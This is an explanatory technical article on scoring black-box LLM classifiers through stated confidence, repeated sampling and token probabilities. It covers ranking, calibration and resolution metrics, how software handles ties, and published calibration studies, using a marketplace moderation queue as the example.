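# Getting probability scores from black-box language model classifiers: verbalized confidence, repeated sampling and token probabilities

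## Why a yes/no answer is not enough, and three ways to get a score

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Given a rule and asked whether a message breaks it, an LLM can answer "yes" or "no", which makes it a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Companies use LLM classifiers for content moderation, fraud detection and product sorting, partly because they need few or no labelled examples. A conventional classifier computes a number for each case and derives the label from it, but an LLM writes the label as text, so anyone who needs the number has to obtain it separately. There are three ways to do this from outside the model: asking the model to state a number, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or reading the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.

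### More flagged messages than reviewers

Suppose an online marketplace uses an LLM to check every message between buyers and sellers for requests to pay outside the platform, which its rules forbid. Users send 10,000 messages a day, and the staff have time to read 200. If the model answers "yes" to 600, the staff can't tell from the labels which 200 are most likely to be violations. If it answers "yes" to only 100, they have time to read 100 more, but the labels don't help them choose among the messages marked "no".

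A score, which is a number attached to each case, solves both problems. The marketplace can use it to rank the messages and set a threshold, and the staff can start at the top of the ranking and stop when the day ends. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) describes the same problem in moderation models that generate their verdicts as text, where operators without a confidence score for each label struggle to set thresholds, prioritize cases and analyse errors.

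Every classifier misses some violations and flags some innocent messages, and those two error rates together make up its operating point. Yes/no answers also limit the marketplace to a single operating point, while a score lets it choose one by setting a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but flags more innocent messages, and a higher one does the reverse. Making the prompt stricter moves the operating point too, but nobody can predict how far, and the model has to process all the messages again.

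Different uses of the same model need different balances of recall (the share of violations it catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that are violations). *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes several ways to use an LLM alongside human reviewers. A model that filters a mostly innocent queue before people see it needs high recall, because nobody will read what it removes. A model meant to catch severe cases also needs a minimum precision. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator of moderation queues, links these choices to staffing, since how well a platform uses its reviewers' time depends on where it sets the thresholds.

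The operator may also tighten or loosen the rule itself. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 4,000 moderation test items on five levels of severity, then drew the line between safe and unsafe differently for strict, moderate and loose settings. Their own model writes a risk score from 0 to 100, and the operator switches between the three settings by moving the threshold to 20, 40 or 60. Having a score does not guarantee good results in every setting. Ding and colleagues also converted the answers of existing safe/unsafe models into probabilities and tuned a threshold for each setting. One of those models, Qwen3Guard, still had a 19.2% lower F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) in its worst setting than in its best. A plausible reason is that such a probability reflects how certain the model is that an item breaks the rule, and a model can be as certain about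 a mild violation as about a severe one.

### How a model arrives at "yes" or "no"

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. When the marketplace's model reaches its answer, most of the probability usually lies on "yes", "no" and variants such as "Yes". The printed answer shows which token the software picked, but not how probable each token was.

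The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, the software picks "yes" in 80% of runs at T = 1, about 67% at T = 2, and about 94% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, by convention, it always picks the most likely token. Some providers don't let the caller control this setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a temperature sent to that Anthropic model has no effect.

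Providers that reveal token probabilities return them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative values. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for users of Google's models, includes an example in which the model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Exponentiating these values gives probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

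Many models first write a reasoning trace, which is text they generate while working towards an answer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained moderation models at Meta to do this. The model goes through the policy step by step, then fills in a short form by marking each part of the policy and the conclusion true or false. The probabilities of the final true and false therefore depend on the trace as well as the prompt, and a second run at a temperature above zero can produce a different trace.

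### Three levels of access

What a user can measure depends on what the provider reveals. With text-only access, the user sends a prompt and gets back words. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, call a model black-box only if the user can't see its weights (the learned numbers inside the model), activations (the intermediate values it computes), token probabilities or logits (the raw values from which it computes those probabilities). The next level of access adds a few log-probabilities to the text. The service in Dong's guide returns them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, while some providers return none. At the third level, the user runs the model and can inspect or retrain all of it.

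Papers define "black-box" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) classes token probabilities as white-box information, along with the model's internals. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) puts them between black-box and white-box. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats a score built from token probabilities as the black-box baseline, because it needs only the model's output. In practice, the choice of method depends on whether the provider returns log-probabilities. If it doesn't, only the first two of the following methods are available.

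### The three scores

Suppose a message on the marketplace reads, "Card fees are silly. Can we sort out the money when you pick it up?" The writer may want to pay outside the platform, or may only be asking when to pay.

**Verbalized confidence** is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is or how probable something is. After the rule and the message, the prompt might end: "Does this message break the rule? Answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely your answer is to be right." The model might return "no, 70". This takes one call and works with text-only access. What the number means depends on the prompt's wording. Xiong and colleagues ask for an answer and the confidence in that answer, and define confidence in the prompt as how likely the answer is to be true. They also test a version that asks for several guesses, each with a probability. Beyazit and colleagues'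 standard prompt asks for a probability for every class and, in the same reply, a separate probability that the decision is correct.

**Sampled frequency** needs no number from the model. The prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", and the marketplace sends it, say, ten times at a temperature above zero. If six answers come back "no" and four "yes", the sampled frequency of "yes" is 0.4. In general, for M repeated answers,

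sampled frequency of a label = (number of answers that give the label) / M.

This method also needs only the model's text output. It measures how much the model's answers vary under a given prompt and temperature. Each repetition adds to the cost, especially if every answer includes a reasoning trace.

**Token probability** comes from the next-token distribution itself. The marketplace sends the same yes/no prompt once and asks the provider for log-probabilities at the position of the answer. Suppose it receives −0.48 for "No", −1.20 for "Yes", −3.2 for "yes" and −3.9 for "no", which correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02. The remaining 0.02 lies on tokens that are not answers. The score adds up the variants of each answer and leaves the rest out:

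s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.64) ≈ 0.35.

*Auditing the Judge* uses this formula and describes the bare verdict as a one-bit degradation of it, because all values on the same side of the cut-off become the same word. Meta's Llama Guard, an early LLM moderator, already used this idea. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues trained the model to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so that a user could read the score from the probability of the first token. Such a score can indicate near-certainty even when the case is doubtful. In one example, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) asks a model whether an article contains enough information to answer a question it only partly covers. The model answers "True" with a probability of 99.59%. The guide notes that this figure measures certainty about the classification, not whether the classification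 is correct.

### Confidence in the answer and class probability

The 70 in "no, 70" is not the probability that the message breaks the rule. It is the model's confidence in the answer: the probability that the label it chose is correct. The marketplace wants to rank messages by the class probability, the probability that the message is a violation, whatever label the model chose. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, give the conversion. Write c for the confidence in the answer and s for the class probability. Then

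s = c if the label is positive ("yes"),
s = 1 − c if the label is negative ("no").

With only two labels, any probability not given to "no" belongs to "yes", so the reply "no, 70" becomes s = 0.30. This conversion doesn't work with three or more labels, because the remaining probability could belong to any of the other labels.

Four more messages show what happens to a queue without the conversion.

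| Message | Answer | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay by bank transfer and I'll take 10% off." | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "I'd rather have cash, is that a problem?" | yes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "How do you usually like to be paid?" | no | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "Is the bike still available?" | no | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Sorting by c puts the question about the bike in a tie for first place, so a reviewer reads it before the request for cash. This happens because c ranks a confident "no" above a hesitant "yes", even though the model rated the bike question almost certainly innocent and the request for cash slightly more likely than not to be a violation. If we sort by s instead, the request for cash (0.55) ranks far above the bike question (0.05), and the two hesitant messages are next to each other, as they should be.

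The same mistake is possible with the other two methods. The share of repeated answers that agree with the majority is a confidence in the answer, and so is the probability of the token the model printed. The share of "yes" answers and the normalized probability of "yes" are class probabilities and need no conversion. Sun and colleagues argue that LLM confidence has a poor reputation partly because people mix up these two quantities. They do not dismiss the earlier work, because confidence in the answer is the right thing to evaluate when deciding whether to trust an answer. A score that fails as a measure of one quantity may still pass as a measure of the other, so readers need to know which one the researchers measured to interpret a published result.

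### Selective prediction

So far the staff have read the likeliest violations. Many operators organize the work differently and let the system settle the clear cases in both directions, while people take the doubtful ones. This is selective prediction: the system accepts the model's answer only above a confidence threshold and passes on the rest. The ranking by s does not serve this purpose directly, because the clear cases lie at both of its ends. Sun and colleagues therefore take "yes" as the prediction when s is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise, and compute the confidence in that prediction as

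q = max(s, 1 − s).

The system handles a case alone if q reaches the threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. At a threshold of 0.9, it would handle the messages about the bank transfer and the bike alone (both q = 0.95) and send the other two (both q = 0.55) to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Operators usually fix the risk they can tolerate, for example 5%, and look for the threshold that gives the most coverage within that limit.

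For verbalized confidence, q equals c whenever c is at least 0.5, which held for more than 97% of the examples in Sun and colleagues' data. The number that put the bike at the top of the review queue is therefore the right one for deciding which answers to accept unread. In the remaining cases, the model's stated confidence in its own label is below 0.5. For example, a "no" with c = 0.3 converts to s = 0.7, so the thresholded prediction becomes "yes".

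The rule q ≥ threshold treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" alike, but moderation often needs to treat them differently. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two situations. When users have reported content, the system automatically removes items whose probability of being harmful passes a threshold, and moderators review the rest. For the much larger stream of new content, the system skips inspection of items whose probability of being harmless is high enough, and moderators again review the rest. A marketplace can combine the two approaches by blocking a message when s is above 0.98, letting it through when s is below 0.05, and sending everything in between to staff.

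## Ranking, calibration and resolution are different properties

A marketplace that blocks messages scoring above 0.98 and allows those scoring below 0.05 needs its scores to have three properties. The first is ranking quality. Violations must usually score higher than innocent messages, or no threshold will separate them. The second is calibration, which means that about 2 in 100 messages scoring 0.98 are innocent. The third is resolution, which means that the scores take enough different values. If the model only ever gives 0.90, 0.95 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.96 to 0.98 changes nothing. A score can have any one of these properties without the other two, and each has its own metrics.

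The table below has only eight messages, so you can work out the metrics by hand. The fine score is a made-up class probability. The rounded score replaces each fine score with the nearest of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, as if the model could output only those three numbers.

| Message | Breaks the rule? | Fine score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| C | no | 0.91 | 0.95 |
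| D | yes | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| E | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F | no | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| G | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| H | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Ranking quality

The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. To calculate it, pair every positive with every negative and count:

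AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives).

The half credit amounts to breaking ties at random, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains. Four violations and four innocent messages make 16 pairs. On the fine score, the innocent message C outscores the violations D and E, and the violations win the other 14 pairs, so AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Rounding leaves 11 wins, 4 ties and 1 loss, so AUROC is (11 + 4/2)/16 = 0.8125. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

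The drop from 0.875 to 0.8125 is small, but the loss at the top of the queue is larger. With the fine score, a threshold of 0.93 catches A and B without a false alarm. With the rounded score, any threshold low enough to catch a violation also flags C, so an operator who can't accept false alarms can't catch any violations.

The ROC curve plots recall, also called the true positive rate, against the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent messages that a threshold flags. The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of innocent messages flagged and TN the number not flagged. Beyazit and colleagues print FP / (FP + TP) instead, where TP is the number of violations caught. This is presumably a slip, because that formula gives one minus precision.

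AUROC can also be applied to a model's confidence in its answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it as the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common violations are. With a hundred copies of each innocent message, the fine score would still have an AUROC of 0.875, but a threshold of 0.88 would catch three violations and raise 100 false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve does register this change. One common version of it is average precision. Starting from the highest threshold and moving down,

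average precision = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall × precision at that threshold).

On the fine score, each violation adds a quarter to recall, at precisions of 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so average precision is 0.89. On the rounded score it is 0.73. These values are hard to judge alone, because a random ranking scores about π, the share of positives in the data, which is 0.5 here. Sun and colleagues correct for this with

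normalized area = (area − π) / (1 − π),

which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The fine score gets 0.78 and the rounded score 0.46.

Selective prediction ranks cases by q, the confidence in the thresholded prediction, so it needs a different curve. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted cases as the operator lowers the threshold on q and accepts more cases. The area under this curve, AURC, is lower for better scores. If the marketplace tolerates a 20% error rate, it can accept seven of the eight messages using the fine score, with one error, and six using the rounded score. At a 5% tolerance, it can accept two using the fine score and none using the rounded score.

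### Calibration

A class probability is calibrated if, among the messages that score 0.8, about 80% are violations. Since few messages have exactly the same score, the most common metric, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them into bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share of positives in the bin − mean score in the bin|.

When the score measures confidence in the answer, the share of correct answers replaces the share of positives. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. The fine score has an ECE of 0.155 with two equal bins and 0.31 with a hundred, which put each message in its own bin. The problem is exaggerated here because there are only eight messages, but it also affects larger datasets when bins contain few cases.

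The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = mean of (s − y)²,

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 for an innocent message. It is 0.176 for the fine score and 0.181 for the rounded one, so by this measure rounding costs almost nothing. The Brier score does not measure calibration alone, because it also rewards a score for telling cases apart. If every message scores 0.5, ECE is zero, since half of them are violations, but the Brier score is 0.25, worse than either score in the table.

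### Resolution

Sun and colleagues measure resolution on q because selective prediction applies its threshold to q. Converting s to q can merge values, because class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both become q = 0.9. Their first metric, G_q, is the number of distinct values of q in the test data after rounding to four decimals. Cases with the same q pass or fail a fixed threshold together, so a score with six levels offers at most six operating points. If the software offers only a fixed set of thresholds, the number of operating points also can't exceed the number of thresholds. The fine score has eight levels of q and the rounded score has three.

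A count of levels can mislead if almost all cases share one of them, or if the levels crowd into a narrow band. Sun and colleagues therefore also divide the range of q from 0.5 to 1 into 20 equal bins and compute the entropy

H_q = −sum over bins of p_b × ln(p_b),

where p_b is the share of cases in bin b. Entropy is 0 if all cases fall into one bin and ln 20, about 3.0, if they spread evenly over all 20. The fine score has an entropy of 1.91 and the rounded score 1.04. A thousand distinct values between 0.990 and 0.999 would have an entropy of zero.

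Beyazit and colleagues evaluate the operating points that thresholds can achieve rather than the scores themselves. They divide the range of each metric (precision, recall or false positive rate) into equal cells, and define operational granularity for that metric as the smallest cell width at which every cell contains at least one achievable operating point. Lower is better. If the available thresholds give recalls of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, every quarter of the range contains a point, so the granularity is at most 0.25. Fifty thresholds with recalls all above 0.90 do worse, because most of the range is empty. In one of their tests, counting 20 repeated answers produced 97 distinct scores and a single stated probability produced 15, but the repeated answers had worse granularity in recall (0.552 compared with 0.451).

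### One property at a time

Extreme cases show how independent the properties are. Suppose half of all messages break the rule.

A classifier that scores every violation 0.52 and every innocent message 0.51 ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But all the messages at 0.52 are violations and none at 0.51 are, so each score differs from the actual violation rate by about 0.5. The classifier also uses only two score levels.

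If half the messages are positive, a classifier that scores every message 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its score has only one level and an AUROC of 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the equivalent for confidence in the answer. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

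Finally, a classifier could give each message a random number between 0 and 1. Its resolution would be excellent, because thresholds could select almost any share of the messages. But its ranking would be no better than chance, and its calibration would be poor, since half of the messages scoring around 0.9 would be innocent. Beyazit and colleagues point out that such random scores would minimize their granularity measure, so they also require that the classification loss not increase.

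### What recalibration can change

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one, usually using a function fitted to labelled cases. If the function is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the scores and any ties, so every pairwise comparison used to compute AUROC has the same result and AUROC does not change. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this invariance as one reason for the metric's popularity.

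With the rounded score, violations make up three of the four messages at 0.95, one of the two at 0.60 and none of the two at 0.10. Replacing the three scores with these observed rates, 0.75, 0.50 and 0, lowers ECE on these messages from 0.15 to zero. The Brier score improves from 0.181 to 0.156, and the remaining 0.156 comes from violations and innocent messages that share a score. AUROC remains 0.8125, there are still three score levels, and no threshold separates C from A, B and D.

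Recalibration can separate two scores that look identical only if they already differed before being rounded for display. At four decimals, 0.99996 and 0.99999 both print as 1.0000. Temperature scaling divides a score's logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), by a constant. With a constant of 4, the two scores become about 0.926 and 0.947. An operator who had stored the exact values could have told them apart without recalibration.

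The invariance applies to the ranking by s, but selective prediction ranks by q. Before the correction, the four messages at 0.95 had the highest q, followed by G and H at 0.90. Afterwards, G and H had q = 1 and the others had 0.75, so the marketplace could accept two answers without an error, where previously it had to accept four, including one error. A strictly increasing correction of s can therefore change the risk-coverage curve. Temperature scaling cannot change the curve, as Sun and colleagues note, because it treats both sides of 0.5 symmetrically and preserves the order of q.

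### What lies between two thresholds

With the rounded score, the marketplace can flag nothing, A to D, A to F, or everything. As pairs of false positive rate and recall, these choices are (0, 0), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). To compute an area, software has to interpolate between these points. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with a straight line, while stepwise interpolation keeps recall at its previous value until the false positive rate reaches the next point. The area is 0.8125 with linear interpolation and 0.6875 with stepwise interpolation. These match the earlier pair counts of 13/16 with half credit for ties and 11/16 with no credit for ties.

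Breaking ties at random makes the straight line between two points on a ROC curve achievable, on average. Suppose the marketplace flags each of the four messages at 0.95 with a probability of one half. On average it catches 1.5 of the four violations and flags 0.5 of the four innocent messages, which is the point (0.125, 0.375), halfway along the line. Other probabilities give the other points on it. Merdjanovska and colleagues call stepwise interpolation the correct choice for scores with few levels, because a straight line implies gradual changes that no threshold produces, and they are right for fixed thresholds without random tie-breaking.

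A review queue often works this way. If 600 messages tie for the top score and the staff can read only 200 of them, the line gives their expected result as long as the order within the tie is unrelated to the labels. Random tie-breaking is harder to defend for automatic blocking, because chance would decide which of two users with identical scores is blocked.

On a precision-recall plot, random tie-breaking produces, on average, a curve between two points rather than a straight line. Suppose 10 of 20 violations are alone at the top score, and the other 10 share the next level with 90 innocent messages. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0.5 and 20/110, or 0.18, at a recall of 1. If the marketplace flags the top level and a random half of the second, it expects 15 violations and 45 false alarms, a precision of 0.25 at a recall of 0.75. The straight line puts precision there at 0.59. *Inherent Limits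 on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) states the general rule that combining two classifiers does not give precision and recall values on the line between them. Average precision avoids the problem by using the precision of the point with the higher recall, here 0.18, for the whole gap. The total area is 0.80 with the straight line, 0.66 with the average curve from random tie-breaking, and 0.59 with average precision.

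Risk-coverage curves also bend across large ties. Suppose 60 of 100 answers share the top confidence and include 3 errors, while the other 40 share a lower confidence and include 12. An operator who tolerates 10% errors can accept 60 answers with a fixed threshold. Adding 15 of the other 40 at random raises this to 75, with 7.5 expected errors in total. Linear interpolation between the two thresholds gives 80. Merdjanovska and colleagues, who plot the same information as accuracy against the share of rejected answers, treat random tie-breaking as an approximation of linear interpolation, but in this example the straight line is still too optimistic. Straight lines across large ties are therefore wrong for both risk-coverage and precision-recall curves, whether the operator uses a fixed threshold or breaks ties at random.

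### What the software does with ties

Papers differ in how they handle ties in AUROC. The formula in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense has no term for ties, and taken literally it would give the rounded score an AUROC of 11/16. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe stepwise interpolation as the default for AUROC and cite a study by John Muschelli, but he found the opposite in his tests.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, ran one small dataset through several statistics programs. The predictor took only two values, and its AUROC was 0.604 with half credit for ties and 0.364 with none. Four R packages, the Python library scikit-learn, SAS and Stata's roctab command all returned 0.604, while Stata's rocreg command returned 0.364. One of the R packages, fbroc, drew a stepped curve by default but reported the area under straight lines joining the points. According to scikit-learn's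 *sklearn.metrics.roc curve*, removing points that lie on a line between their neighbours leaves the area unchanged, which is consistent with the test because it is true only if straight lines join the points.

Muschelli prefers a stepped ROC curve for predictors that are discrete by nature. His second predictor has four levels, and so more thresholds than the two-level one, but its AUROC is nearly the same under the usual rule of half credit for ties. Without that credit, the AUROC calculated from his counts is 0.476 for four levels and 0.364 for two. This version reflects the extra thresholds, but a constant score gets 0 instead of 0.5, so 0.5 no longer marks chance. It seems clearer to keep the half credit, which gives the expected result of breaking ties at random, and to report the number of levels separately.

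For other curves, the choice of function matters more. According to scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the library's general-purpose area function, auc, uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins points with straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that researchers often apply it to accuracy-rejection curves, and in their own comparison, replacing the straight lines with steps changed the order of the methods. For precision-recall curves, *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten tools. Given the same predictions about which blood cells belonged to a certain type, the tools returned six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684, although most of them agreed on AUROC. One tool, PerfMeas, breaks ties by the order of the input file, so listing the positives first can raise its result.

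The problem appears to affect the precision-recall areas of Sun and colleagues as well. In their data, GPT-5-nano has a single level of q on all three datasets, and its accuracy matches the share of positives, π, as if it had answered "yes" with the same confidence every time. A constant score gives only one precision-recall point, with a precision of π at a recall of 1, so its area should be π, or 0 after normalization. The published areas are 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811. These equal (1 + π)/2, the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 down to π, which is 0.5 after normalization. On the biomedical dataset PubMedQA, the constant score therefore has a larger area than Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, which has four levels and a normalized area of 0.41.

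## Verbalized confidence: asking the model for a number

GPT-5-nano's constant score was a verbalized confidence. Most models vary their stated numbers more, but how reliable those numbers are depends on the model, the difficulty of the cases and the form of the request.

### Four forms of the request

The table shows four ways to ask about the marketplace's ambiguous message on card fees. The replies are invented.

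| Form | What the prompt asks | Reply | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and number together | Does this message break the rule? Answer yes or no, then say how likely your answer is to be right. | no, 70 | 0.30 |
| Number in a second call | The answer to this question was "no". How likely is it to be right? | 60 | 0.40 |
| Several guesses | Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is right. | no 65, yes 35 | 0.35 |
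| Direct class probability | How likely is it that this message breaks the rule? | 35 | 0.35 |

The number can depend only on the text before it, so the form of the request matters. If the label comes first, the model is rating a choice it has already written down. The label and the number can also be requested in separate calls. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) puts the question about confidence in the same conversation. Xiong and colleagues asked it in a new session, because people often find mistakes more easily in other people's answers than in their own.

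Asking for several guesses makes the model list alternatives and give each a probability. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where considering other answers reduces people's overconfidence. With a yes/no question, two guesses cover every possibility, so their probabilities contain the same information as a class probability. Asking directly for the class probability skips the label, so there is nothing to convert, and it works with more than two labels. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1.

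The model can also choose a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely", which the user then translates into a number. Tian and colleagues tried using either numbers from a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. With GPT-3.5 on science exam questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey numbers and 0.064 with the measured accuracies. An improvement is expected because replacing each phrase with its measured accuracy is a form of recalibration.

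### Better calibrated than sampling, but overconfident

Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced verbalized confidence in 2022. According to Xiong and colleagues, Lin's group mainly trained a model on datasets that specified what confidence to state, and left open what a model without that training would write if asked for its confidence.

Tian and colleagues tested this on five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. This training tends to concentrate a model's probability on the preferred answer, even when several answers are plausible, so the probabilities may no longer match how often the answers are right. The researchers asked about 2,800 open questions and compared the stated numbers with the model's own answer probabilities. Because most providers did not return token probabilities,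 they estimated these from how often each answer appeared in ten samples. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4 on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, two guesses | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
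| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The stated numbers were better calibrated on all three datasets, and asking for more guesses helped most on the harder ones. A second call did not help, and with GPT-3.5 and a single guess it raised the ECE on all three datasets, for example from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ.

Ranking improved less reliably than calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. For GPT-4 with one guess, stated numbers were slightly worse than sampled frequency on TriviaQA (0.937 compared with 0.950), slightly better on SciQ and much better on TruthfulQA (0.622 compared with 0.462). For Claude 1, sampled frequency ranked answers better on all three datasets. The gains are therefore mainly in calibration, where an ECE of 0.350 is still a large error.

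Xiong and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in the same year, after testing five models on tasks such as arithmetic, ethics and professional law. When they asked only for an answer and a confidence, most of the stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy at each confidence level was far below the stated value. Better prompts reduced the calibration error considerably, but the stated confidences were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. These findings are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, since stated confidences can be too high and still be better calibrated than the alternative.

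### How newer models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 four-choice questions, which they wrote themselves and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated the probability that its answer was right. If a reply contained no usable answer, the researchers counted it as a random guess with 25% confidence.

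The main metric is the Brier score. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would score if it always stated 100% confidence and was wrong 36.7% of the time. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not all models are overconfident.

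The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which makes the models hard to compare on confidence alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so varying the confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10. On this evidence, the volunteer was better than Gemini at judging which of their own answers were right.

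Michael and colleagues used more questions and older models. They registered their analysis plan in advance, then gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. This pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, also occurs in people.

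Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so LifeEval was designed to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% on average, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, compared with 92.0%. The stated probabilities rose with the margin, but by less than the true ones. Models that reason before answering came closer to the true values.

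If a model outputs 85% for both easy and hard cases, one correction can't fix both. Suppose the marketplace fits a correction on ordinary messages, most of which are easy. When sellers start to disguise their requests, the messages will become harder to classify and the corrected scores will be too confident again.

### What the number reports

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that a model's stated confidence is connected to its answer, rather than just a phrase it has learned to produce. They examined activations inside open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, using a prompt that contained a question, the model's earlier answer and then a place for the confidence. The activations at the line break directly after the answer already contained information that affects the stated confidence. Activations at one position cannot depend on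 later text, so the model had computed this information before it reached the place for the confidence.

The researchers tested whether the activations at the line break encoded confidence, and not just the content of the answer, by copying them from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect. The activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. The stated confidence therefore reflects some evaluation of the answer, but not necessarily an accurate one. For Gemma 3 27B, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

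Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain information about their own accuracy that they fail to use when they state their confidence. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they measured how often each model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict this accuracy from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence number that the model would state. The two probes' directions in activation space were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04.

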